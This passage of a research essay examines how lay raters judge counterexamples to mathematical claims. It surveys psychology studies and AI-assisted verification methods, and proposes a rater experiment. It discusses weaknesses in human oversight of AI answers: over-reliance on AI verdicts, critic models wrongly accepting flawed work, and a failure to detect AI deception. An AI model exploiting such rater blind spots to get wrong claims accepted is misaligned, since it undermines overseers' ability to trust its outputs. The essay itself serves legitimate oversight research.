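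In another experiment, Hamami and Amalric gave Harvard undergraduates a diagram with each inference. For the inferences that might require resizing the circles, one group saw diagrams in which sliding the circles could never produce a counterexample, and answered correctly 29% of the time. The other group saw diagrams in which sliding could produce one, and answered correctly 65% of the time. The circles crossed in both sets of diagrams, so both showed confirming instances. An accurate illustration of a false claim can therefore make it easier or harder to notice that the claim is false.

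These adults had the most trouble searching for a counterexample, and a rater who is given one doesn't have to search. But no one in the experiments had to judge a misapplied counterexample, so the results don't show how often a lay rater would accept one.

### Checking a case against a definition

A rater may understand how refutation works and still misjudge whether a case meets the hypotheses, especially if a technical term also has an everyday meaning. Mathematicians usually call a sequence increasing if no term is smaller than the one before it, and decreasing if no term is larger. By these definitions, 3, 3, 3, … is both increasing and decreasing, while 0, 1, 0, 1, … is neither.

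In *The Role of Definitions in Example Classification*, Alcock and Simpson (2009) asked 187 first-year mathematics students at a leading British university to classify ten sequences. The students first used their own understanding of the words. They then saw the two definitions, heard a short explanation and classified the sequences again.

| Sequence | Correct answer | Correct before the definitions | Correct after |
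|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, … | both | 0 | 86 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, … | neither | 93 | 132 |
| 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, … | neither | 21 | 127 |
| 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, … | increasing | 162 | 143 |

The definitions helped with most sequences, but only 54 students (29%) classified all ten correctly. On the last sequence in the table, the students did slightly worse than before. Some may have read "at least as large" as "larger". Others may have called 0, 1, 0, 1, … both increasing and decreasing because every step goes either up or down, although the definitions require every step to go the same way. All the students needed top grades in school mathematics to get their places.

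Mistakes like these can lead a rater to reject a valid counterexample or accept an invalid one. The sequence 3, 3, 3, … refutes the claim that an increasing sequence always rises above its first term eventually, but a rater who uses the everyday meaning of "increasing" would reject it because it never rises. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, … doesn't refute the true claim that once an increasing sequence reaches 1, it never drops below 1 again, because the sequence isn't increasing. A rater who sees only its upward trend might still accept it as a counterexample. Before they saw the definitions, 60 of the 187 students called this sequence increasing and another 86 called it both increasing and decreasing.

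People can also get the arithmetic wrong. One of the 13-year-olds Yopp and colleagues interviewed thought she had refuted the claim that the product of two square numbers is always square. Her counterexample was 4 × 9, which she had worked out as 45. The correct answer is 36, which is 6 × 6. She noticed the mistake only after reading a proof of the claim and rechecking her calculation.

### Reading a rule backwards

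In the checklist of misapplied counterexamples, 15 refutes only the converse of the claim that every whole number ending in 0 is divisible by 5. Someone who reads "if P, then Q" as also meaning "if Q, then P" may miss this and think the refutation is sound.

Everyday conversation encourages people to read "if" as "only if" as well. A parent who tells a child "if you finish your dinner, you can have dessert" usually also means there will be no dessert otherwise. In mathematics, "if P, then Q" does not imply that Q is false when P is false.

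Psychologists study this with rules about letters and numbers, such as "if the letter is A, then the number is 3." The table shows four inferences someone might make from this rule and another piece of information. Alcock and Attridge report the table's last three percentages from a 2007 study in which Evans and colleagues tested non-mathematics undergraduates on abstract rules like this one.

| Further information | Inference | Valid? | How often people accept it |
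|---|---|---|---|
| The letter is A. | The number is 3. | yes | almost always |
| The number is not 3. | The letter is not A. | yes | 50% |
| The letter is not A. | The number is not 3. | no | 47% |
| The number is 3. | The letter is A. | no | 74% |

The students accepted the reversed inference in the last row more often than the valid one in the second row. Mathematical training helps only somewhat. Alcock and Attridge's mathematics students correctly rejected the reversed inference an average of 1.8 times out of four.

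But a person who makes the reversed inference may still reject a misapplied counterexample. When psychologists ask directly which cases make "if P, then Q" false, adults generally choose P without Q, and many call the cases without P irrelevant. Some also count Q without P as a violation, and they are the people most likely to believe that 15 refutes the claim. The 74% therefore suggests a risk, but it doesn't estimate how many raters would make this mistake.

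A puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason tests whether people know where to look for a violation of a rule. Ezzat and Rodney (2021), in *The Cognition of Counterexample in Mathematics Students*, gave a version of it to 62 trainee teachers at the University of Winnipeg, most of whom had weak to adequate skills in arithmetic and algebra. Six cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, Q, 3, 4 and 9. The rule is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The trainees had to choose the cards they needed to turn over to find out whether any card broke the rule.

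The answer is A, 3 and 9, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. The 4 cannot break it, whatever is on the back. Only two or three trainees got this right (the article gives both figures), while 26 chose A and 4.

The reversed reading doesn't fully explain this. A person who thought that vowels and even numbers always go together would have to turn over all six cards, and only 12 trainees chose to do so. Those who chose A and 4 may have picked the cards mentioned in the rule, or looked for cards that would confirm it. Either habit is a problem for a rater who has to decide which cases to test.

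Experts find the puzzle difficult too. Ezzat and Rodney cite a study by Inglis and Simpson at the University of Warwick in which 8% of history students, 29% of mathematics students and 49% of mathematics staff solved it. The participants volunteered online, so the percentages may not be typical.

Buchbinder and Zazkis make a similar slip when they explain why Dina's construction works. If two sides of one triangle match two sides of another, and the angles between them also match, then the third sides are equal. They argue that the triangles in Dina's figure don't match in this way, so their third sides differ. This is the invalid inference from "not P" to "not Q" in the third row of the table. For example, a right-angled triangle with short sides of 1 and 8 doesn't match one with short sides of 4 and 7, but the longest side of both is √65. Dina's figure is still a counterexample, because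 its equal diagonals rule out such a coincidence.

The same rule is much easier to understand in a familiar setting. Ezzat and Rodney taught the trainees using the example of an inspector enforcing a law that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 18. The inspector has to check the people drinking alcohol and the people under 18. An adult drinking orange juice is at least 18 but isn't drinking alcohol, just as 15 is divisible by 5 but doesn't end in 0, and nobody would think the adult had broken the law.

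### Corrections that look like refutations

People may also accept a refutation that contains no counterexample. Suppose a model claims that every multiple of 4 is even, and a second model replies, "False. It should be that every multiple of 2 is even." Both statements are true. The second is more general, but it does not refute the first because it does not contradict it.

Alcock and Attridge tested how well students judge counterexamples. They studied 173 students at a British university, most with high grades in school mathematics, in the third week of a course on real analysis (the theory behind calculus). Each student judged whether three statements were true, all of which were false, and gave a counterexample or a brief reason for any they called false. For each statement, the students then saw a counterexample and a corrected version, judged whether each was a valid answer, and chose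 the better one.

| Statement | Counterexample | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| If x < 3, then 1/x > 1/3. | x = −2, since −1/2 is less than 1/3 | If 0 < x < 3, then 1/x > 1/3. |
| For all numbers a and b, \|a + b\| < \|a\| + \|b\|. | a = 1 and b = 6, since both sides are 7 | For all numbers a and b, \|a + b\| ≤ \|a\| + \|b\|. |
| A sequence is increasing exactly when each term is at least as large as the term two places earlier. | 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, 5, 4, 6, … | A sequence is increasing exactly when each term is at least as large as the one before. |

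The first two corrections follow from the original statements, so they can't refute them. If 1/x were greater than 1/3 for every x below 3, it would also be greater for every x between 0 and 3. If one quantity is always smaller than another, it is always smaller or equal. The third correction is the definition of an increasing sequence. It contradicts the original only if some sequence passes one test and fails the other, and we need the counterexample to show that such a sequence exists.

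The students' answers were as follows:

| | Reciprocals | Absolute values | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before seeing the suggested answers** | | | |
| Called the statement true | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| Gave a counterexample, with or without a correction | 73% | 50% | 21% |
| Gave only a correction | 3% | 25% | 42% |
| **Judging the suggested answers** | | | |
| Accepted both as valid | 69% | 66% | 55% |
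| Accepted the counterexample but not the correction | 26% | 21% | 19% |
| **Choosing the better answer** | | | |
| Chose the counterexample | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Chose the correction | 31% | 37% | 41% |

The students understood what a counterexample does. Among those who gave a classifiable answer and didn't call the statement about reciprocals true, 96% gave a valid counterexample. They gave fewer valid counterexamples to the other two statements, perhaps because those counterexamples require a pair of numbers or a whole sequence, or because the statements resemble a theorem and a definition from the course.

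The students were much worse at rejecting the corrections. On each statement, more than half accepted both answers as valid, and 60% never both accepted a counterexample and rejected the correction beside it. Only nine of the 173 gave the ideal response to all three statements at every stage.

Students who preferred a correction mostly praised it for being correct or more general. Hardly any objected that a single counterexample wasn't enough: two for the statement about reciprocals, four for the one about absolute values and none for the one about sequences. Their explanations suggest that these students valued a true, well-expressed statement and overlooked whether it contradicted the original, not that they thought a rule could survive its exceptions.

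The wording of the task probably raised the numbers. Students may have read the request for "a counterexample or a brief reason" to mean that either would do, and some may have taken "valid" to mean only that the corrected statement was true. But students who did better on a test of inferences like those in the letter-and-number table also tended to give and prefer counterexamples, though the correlations were small (0.19 to 0.27). On average, those who gave three counterexamples got about two more of the 16 inferences right than those who gave none.

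All three statements were false, so a student persuaded by a correction still reached the right verdict. The same reasoning would lead to the wrong verdict on a true claim, such as the one about multiples of 4. Verdicts on false claims alone therefore don't show whether a rater can recognise a refutation. The same problem arises with proofs. Weber (2008) describes a study by Alcock and Weber in which six of 13 mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, but only two of the six had a legitimate mathematical reason.

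### Claims that people already believe

A rater's existing beliefs can also affect the verdict. The argument about surgeons and musicians is invalid, but it may seem valid to anyone who knows that some surgeons play music.

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked students to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. The students accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. The bias was weaker for valid arguments, where they accepted 89% of those with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones.

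The students judged arguments, not counterexamples, so we can only guess how the bias affects refutations. Raters who believe a false claim may look harder for a reason to dismiss a genuine counterexample, for instance by calling it an exception. If a true claim seems implausible to them, raters may also accept a misapplied counterexample without checking that it satisfies the claim's hypotheses.

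Many people wrongly believe that shapes with equal perimeters have equal areas. A 2 by 4 rectangle and a 5 by 1 rectangle refute this, since both have a perimeter of 12 but their areas are 8 and 5. When Ezzat and Rodney asked their 62 trainees about the claim, half correctly called it false, but only eight of these justified their answer with a counterexample. In contrast, 26 trainees refuted the claim that two numbers with a positive sum must both be positive. The belief about area may explain the difference, but it's also easier to think of 5 and −1 than of two suitable shapes.

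### What teaching can change

A short lesson may help people judge counterexamples. Ezzat and Rodney gave their trainees a 75-minute session on conditional statements, which included the example of the inspector, an explanation of the card puzzle and group practice. On a midterm a few weeks later, 21 of 59 trainees (36%) solved a card puzzle with a different rule, compared with about 5% before the lesson. On the same midterm, 41 of the 59 found a counterexample to the claim that if the product of two whole numbers is even, both numbers are even.

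There was no comparison group, and the other questions changed between the tests, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the lesson. The lesson had covered the card puzzle directly, but most of the trainees still got it wrong.

Yopp and colleagues taught 13-year-olds to sort cases into a table with four boxes. For the claim that every whole number ending in 0 is divisible by 5, the table would look like this:

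| | Divisible by 5 | Not divisible by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ends in 0** | 20: fits the claim | a counterexample would go here |
| **Doesn't end in 0** | 15: the claim doesn't apply | 7: the claim doesn't apply |

The table addresses the reversed reading directly by putting cases like 15 in a separate box from counterexamples. It also gives pupils a way to think about proof. A claim is true if nothing can go in the counterexample box, and a proof has to show that this box must stay empty. The pupils practised first with everyday claims, such as "if I have a beagle, then it is a dog", and then with claims about numbers.

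After about three hours of this teaching, the researchers interviewed ten volunteers from the class. They asked what a counterexample to the claim about products of square numbers would look like, and then whether a short algebraic proof ruled out all counterexamples. Eight of the ten clearly explained that a counterexample meets the conditions of a claim but not its conclusion. Nine used the approach in some useful way to assess the proof, and four showed a thorough understanding of it.

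This is encouraging, but the pupils' results are a poor guide to how well the method would work with lay raters. Their teacher had emphasised mathematical argument all year, and half of them had scored at the highest level in mathematics two years running. The study also had no comparison group and didn't measure what the pupils could do before the lessons.

The teaching may also have made some pupils too sceptical. Four of the ten doubted that an argument could rule out every counterexample to a claim about infinitely many numbers. One of them accepted that the proof showed that the product of two squares can be a square, but not that it always is, partly because he didn't trust the algebra to cover every case. Yopp and colleagues suspect that two earlier lessons contributed, in which the class tested a claim on many numbers and became convinced it was true before an obscure counterexample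 refuted it. Raters who see many surprising counterexamples might likewise start to doubt true claims.

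## Arranging the rating task around concrete cases

We can give raters an easier question instead of teaching them to judge refutations. The closest tested precedent comes from database programming. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had people who couldn't read code decide which of several programs was correct. Their method, APEL, shows a person a request in plain English, a tiny database and the answers the candidate programs return when run on that database. The person picks the right answer without seeing any code.

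### Choosing a program without reading it

One request was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate program lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then returns the names that appear on both lists. Even an expert could miss the mistake in the code. But suppose the database contains only Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat. The program returns "Alice", and anyone who understands the request can see this is wrong.

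APEL has to find such databases automatically. For each request, the language model Codex writes many candidate programs. APEL groups those that behave alike and keeps the 16 most common groups, using each group's share of the sample as its starting probability. It then generates large random databases and looks for one that would separate the most likely candidates. It deletes rows from this database at random until at most 30 remain, trying to keep it informative. This resembles shrinking a counterexample, except that the deletions must preserve a disagreement between programs.

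A database is informative if an answer is likely to reduce the uncertainty about which program is right. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

> H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The expected information gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it. If every candidate returns the same output, the gain is zero. If two equally likely candidates return different outputs and the person always answers correctly, the gain is 1 bit, which is all of the initial entropy.

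People make mistakes, so APEL doesn't eliminate a program after one unfavourable answer. It updates each program's probability using Bayes' rule. It multiplies that probability by the chance that the person would have given this answer if the program were right, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that a person knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With two options, that person picks the right one 85% of the time.

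Suppose the faulty program about cats and dogs starts at 60% and a correct one at 40%, and the person twice picks the output that fits the correct program:

| | Faulty program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 60% | 40% |
| After one answer | 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, or 21% of the total | 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34, or 79% |
| After two answers | 4% | 96% |

APEL asks each person at most three questions about a request and stops early if one candidate passes 90%.

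Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students with no experience of the database language to work through 240 requests. On average, 2.5 students saw each request, and the databases had about eight rows. APEL's final program was correct for 75% of requests, compared with 59% for Codex's first choice. Individual answers were right only 72% of the time, so combining them was important. For 12% of requests, none of the candidate programs was correct, so the students' answers could not have helped.

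The database experts who originally wrote programs for these requests also scored 75%. That comparison may favour APEL, because the researchers used APEL themselves to make the answer key and changed 61 of the experts' 240 programs.

Later work changes the question or how it is chosen. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe a situation in words and ask the user to choose among a few possible outcomes, each of which fits a different group of programs. In their test, 18 computing students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to supply an example's output themselves. This is evidence for having people choose an answer rather than produce one, though APEL's annotators never had to produce one. The tool found the right program in all 157 benchmark tasks, but those tasks used a simulated user that answered every question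 correctly.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, choose inputs by information gain and prove a limit on the number of questions. If the right program and its equivalents start with probability p, which is at most ½, and every answer is certain to supply at least γ bits, the search ends after at most

> ⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 1/16 and γ = 1, that is four. But their method permanently eliminates any program that conflicts with an answer, so one mistake can remove the right one. In their experiments the answers came from a source that is always correct. Someone who is right 72% of the time, like APEL's students, would get four independent answers right only 27% of the time.

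### What a rater knows about a query but not about a theorem

APEL works because someone who understands a request usually also knows what the answer should be. But a rater can understand a mathematical claim without knowing whether it is true. If one model outputs that 8,051 is prime and another outputs that it isn't, the rater can only guess until someone supplies the factors 83 × 97.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which discusses AI in university mathematics, calls a check *bounded* if it quickly confirms an answer without reconstructing it, such as substituting a proposed solution back into its equation. Multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8051 is another example. Such checks let people with little skill oversee an AI system, which otherwise takes a lot of skill.

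Combining several raters' answers may not help either. Raters correct each other's slips if they make different mistakes. But if most of them believe that a longer perimeter always means a larger area, a vote will make the wrong answer look more certain.

Raters often know what a claim covers, so APEL's approach could carry over here. For example, it is true that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even. If the translation of this claim into code loses the word "consecutive", a program will offer 3 × 5 = 15 as a counterexample. If a second translation keeps the word, the program can look for a case that only one translation covers and ask the rater, "Is this claim about pairs like 3 and 5?" A rater who answers no has rejected the faulty translation without reading it.

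This won't work for every claim. A rater who takes "increasing" in its everyday sense will give the wrong answer about 3, 3, 3, …, however well the program chooses the question. Both translations may also omit the same word, and then comparing them won't reveal the omission.

### A program, two models and a rater

For mathematical claims, the work could be divided as follows:

1. A model splits the claim into its hypotheses and its conclusion, and translates each into code.
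2. A program does the arithmetic and tests each condition on the proposed counterexample. It discards the case unless every hypothesis holds and the conclusion fails.
3. The rater sees one line per condition, next to the words of the claim that it is supposed to test, and judges whether the lines match the claim.
4. A second model may contest the counterexample, but only by quoting a condition from the claim and explaining how the case violates it. The program tests that condition too, and the rater makes the final decision.

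Consider the false claim that whenever a whole number greater than 1 divides the product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. A model offers the number 6 and the product 4 × 9. The rater sees this:

| Words of the claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a whole number greater than 1" | 6 is a whole number and 6 > 1 | holds |
| "divides the product of two whole numbers" | 4 × 9 = 36 = 6 × 6 | holds |
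| "it divides at least one of them" | 4 ÷ 6 leaves 4, and 9 ÷ 6 leaves 3 | fails |

The rater compares the first two columns to see that each test matches the words beside it, and checks that the table covers the whole claim. Neither step requires any division. The counterexample here is genuine. Suppose the second model objects that 6 is not prime. That is true, but the claim doesn't mention primes, so the model can't quote the word "prime" from it and a program can reject the objection.

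The claim becomes true if it is restricted to primes. Whenever a *prime* number divides the product of two whole numbers, it divides at least one of them. The same case is then a misapplied counterexample because 6 = 2 × 3. With a correct translation, the program finds that 6 isn't prime and discards the case before any rater sees it.

But suppose the translation has turned "a prime number" into "a whole number greater than 1". The program runs the same three tests with the same results, and its arithmetic is correct. The only difference is in the first column, where "a prime number" now appears next to "6 is a whole number and 6 > 1". The rater has to notice that this test is weaker than "a prime number" requires. If the second model quotes "prime" and the program confirms that 6 = 2 × 3, the mismatch is much easier to see.

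The first column must therefore quote the claim exactly. If a model paraphrased it, the paraphrase could omit "prime" as well, and the table would look consistent. The program should also highlight any words of the claim that no line covers.

Each stage leaves some errors for the next:

| Stage | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|
| Translation | A condition is missing or too weak, or was stated elsewhere in the document and never reached the model. |
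| Testing | The code is wrong, as occasionally happened in the SymCE audit, or it tests only finitely many cases of a condition that covers infinitely many. |
| Comparison by the rater | The rater overlooks a mismatch or misunderstands a technical word. |
| Objection | The second model misses the violated condition, or misreads a condition that the case meets. |
| Final decision | The rater gives in to a wrong objection or ignores a right one. |

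The arrangement also does nothing for false claims for which no model proposes a counterexample, or for counterexamples that a program can't test.

### How well a second model judges an objection

Models seem to judge a specific objection more easily than a whole solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system, OSVerify, in which one component proposes as many possible errors as it can and another decides whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

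On research-level proofs, the same model had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen bad item a higher fault score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The two tasks used different items, so some of the gap may come from proposed errors that were easy to dismiss.

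OSVerify left 46% fewer wrong solutions for human review, on average, than a vote among repeated judgements of the whole solution, when both methods had the same low limit on how many valid solutions they could reject. No human raters took part in this test.

A second model still makes both kinds of error. In First Proof's second batch, the critic in *ProofCouncil* accepted a wrong solution that relied on an assertion its references didn't prove. On another problem, it rejected the solution at every stage, although the referees judged the final version correct apart from minor revisions. On a third, a critic that remembered earlier rounds accepted incomplete versions seven times, while a copy without that history rejected all of them. The model that contests a counterexample should therefore start without seeing the conversation that produced it.

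Models may also accept counterexamples too readily. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had Claude Opus 4.5 produce counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts, such as "a game is an activity done for fun". Five people with training in philosophy, including the two researchers, judged 60 of them. They accepted 32% on average, while the same model accepted 60% when it acted as judge. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and the model disagreed, the person had rejected the counterexample.

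For example, the model accepted children's make-believe as a game without fixed rules, but four of the five people didn't consider it a game. Such disagreements are partly about what a word means, and the people often disagreed with each other too. Mathematical definitions usually leave less room for this, so the model and people may disagree less about theorems. But a model that too readily accepts cases as fitting a definition would fail to reject some misapplied counterexamples.

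### Whether AI assistance helps people judge AI answers

The study closest to this task is *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 125 American undergraduates on AI-written solutions to school word problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and judged whether each was correct. Students who read ordinary text were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for those who saw the same steps as a diagram linking each quantity to the ones it came from.

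However, nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong, so anyone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the best group. The students also had to say which step was wrong, and the diagram raised their accuracy on this from 66.1% to 85.2%, so it probably helped them find errors. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the study provides very little evidence of how often people reject correct work. The students could also have solved the problems themselves, whereas a lay rater usually can't prove a theorem.

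Whether assistance helps seems to depend on how much of the conclusion it reveals. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker gave different groups different kinds of help. The main test used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and performed worse than people.

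Showing workers search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict, raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. The evidence did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong, with workers scoring 64.0% with it and 61.5% without it. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further, to 86%, when the verdict was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong. Following an AI system even when it is mistaken is called *over-reliance*.

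In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, to questions the model was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7% alone. The improvement was 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and an insignificant 5.3 when it was wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations by a language model made people accept more AI-generated answers and miss more of the errors.

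Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into smaller parts and giving people the parts the model was unsure about. This helped with several kinds of question but not with detecting deception, probably because the parts were about the subject of a conversation, not whether the AI system was being deceptive. A table of conditions could fail in the same way. If no line mentions "prime", a rater can check every line carefully and still accept the case.

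The evidence for adding an opponent is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate between two copies of a model. Accuracy rose from 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, to 57.6%. A single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements made no significant difference. But when Jain and colleagues showed workers two opposing arguments, accuracy didn't change, perhaps because people ignored both. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports two studies in which assisted judges had no overall advantage. In the second, experts found many of the AI-written guidelines for the judges unhelpful.

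Telling people what to look for may help a little. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people think before accepting an AI system's plan for a writing task. People who had to examine the plan's assumptions were best at judging whether it contained errors, but their advantage was significant only over people who answered "what if" questions, not over people who had no prompt.

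These results support showing the rater the tested conditions without a large "REFUTED" above them. The rater could also record a verdict before seeing the second model's objection, since Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. But the benefits may not last. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, when the workers had more practice, evidence no longer helped, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help at all.

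### An experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have asked lay raters to judge both genuine and misapplied model-made counterexamples to an AI system's mathematical claims. Drucker and Mahowald come closest, but their raters had training in philosophy and judged definitions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), Collins, Jiang and colleagues recorded a participant correcting a model that had offered a degree-2 polynomial with two roots as an example of a polynomial with more roots than its degree. That participant belonged to a group that ranged from mathematics students to professors. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2021) describes how to test whether people understand explained counterexamples, but those counterexamples concern engineering systems such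 as power steering.

The experiment could use pairs of claims like the two about 6 and 4 × 9. As in *Learning to Disprove*, a researcher would make a true theorem false by removing or weakening one hypothesis, and a model would find a counterexample to the false version. The same case would be a misapplied counterexample to the true version. Two mathematicians should confirm every pair. Weakening a hypothesis is better than removing it, because removing it would make the false claims noticeably shorter.

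With 60 such pairs, each rater could see one claim from each of 20 pairs, ten false and ten true, in random order. Raters shouldn't know the proportion. Each case is genuine for some raters and misapplied for others, so nobody can do well just by recognising suspicious-looking numbers. Each rater would also see four false claims with cases that don't refute them, such as 8 offered against the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. These four need a separate score, which would show whether raters judge the case or only the claim.

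Random assignment would put each rater in one of three groups:

- The first group reads the claim and the model's counterexample in ordinary prose.
- The second also sees the table of tested conditions. For the misapplied cases, the table contains the faulty translation, since a correct one would have stopped the case earlier.
- The third sees the same table and sometimes an objection from a second model. To measure over-reliance, seven of the ten misapplied cases would come with a correct objection and three of the ten genuine ones with a wrong one.

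All raters answer "Does this case show that the claim is false?" If they answer no, they mark the words in the claim that the case doesn't satisfy, which shows whether they had the right reason. People who have studied mathematics at university shouldn't take part.

A *hit* is a genuine counterexample that the rater accepts, and a *false alarm* is a misapplied one that the rater accepts. Like the find rate and the false-refutation rate, the two need separate scores. But a table might lower both just by making people more cautious. The standard measure for separating caution from better judgement is

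> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A group with 80% hits and 40% false alarms has d′ ≈ 1.1. So does a group with 66% hits and 25% false alarms, which has become more cautious without getting better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

To estimate the sample size, suppose that raters who read prose accept 40% of the misapplied counterexamples and that the table reduces this to 30%. These are guesses, because nobody has measured either rate. If all judgements were independent, each group would need

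> n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements of misapplied cases, where p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.3. An 80% chance of detecting the difference gives z₂ = 0.84. Comparing two groups with the first calls for a stricter significance level of 2.5% for each comparison, which gives z₁ = 2.24. The result is 9.5 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 428 judgements.

But ten judgements by one person are not independent, since some people accept more claims than others. If the correlation between two judgements by the same rater is 0.2, the number of judgements needed must be multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, which gives about 1,200 judgements, or 120 raters per group. Allowing for one in ten dropping out or answering carelessly, the experiment needs about 400 people. That would also be enough to detect a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70%.

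The estimate depends heavily on both guesses. With a correlation of 0.4, each group would need almost 200 raters. If the table reduced false alarms by only four percentage points, about as much as evidence improved accuracy in the study by Jain and colleagues, each group would need nearly 800 raters even with a correlation of 0.2. A small pilot could measure the correlation and the false-alarm rate for prose before anyone recruits the full sample.
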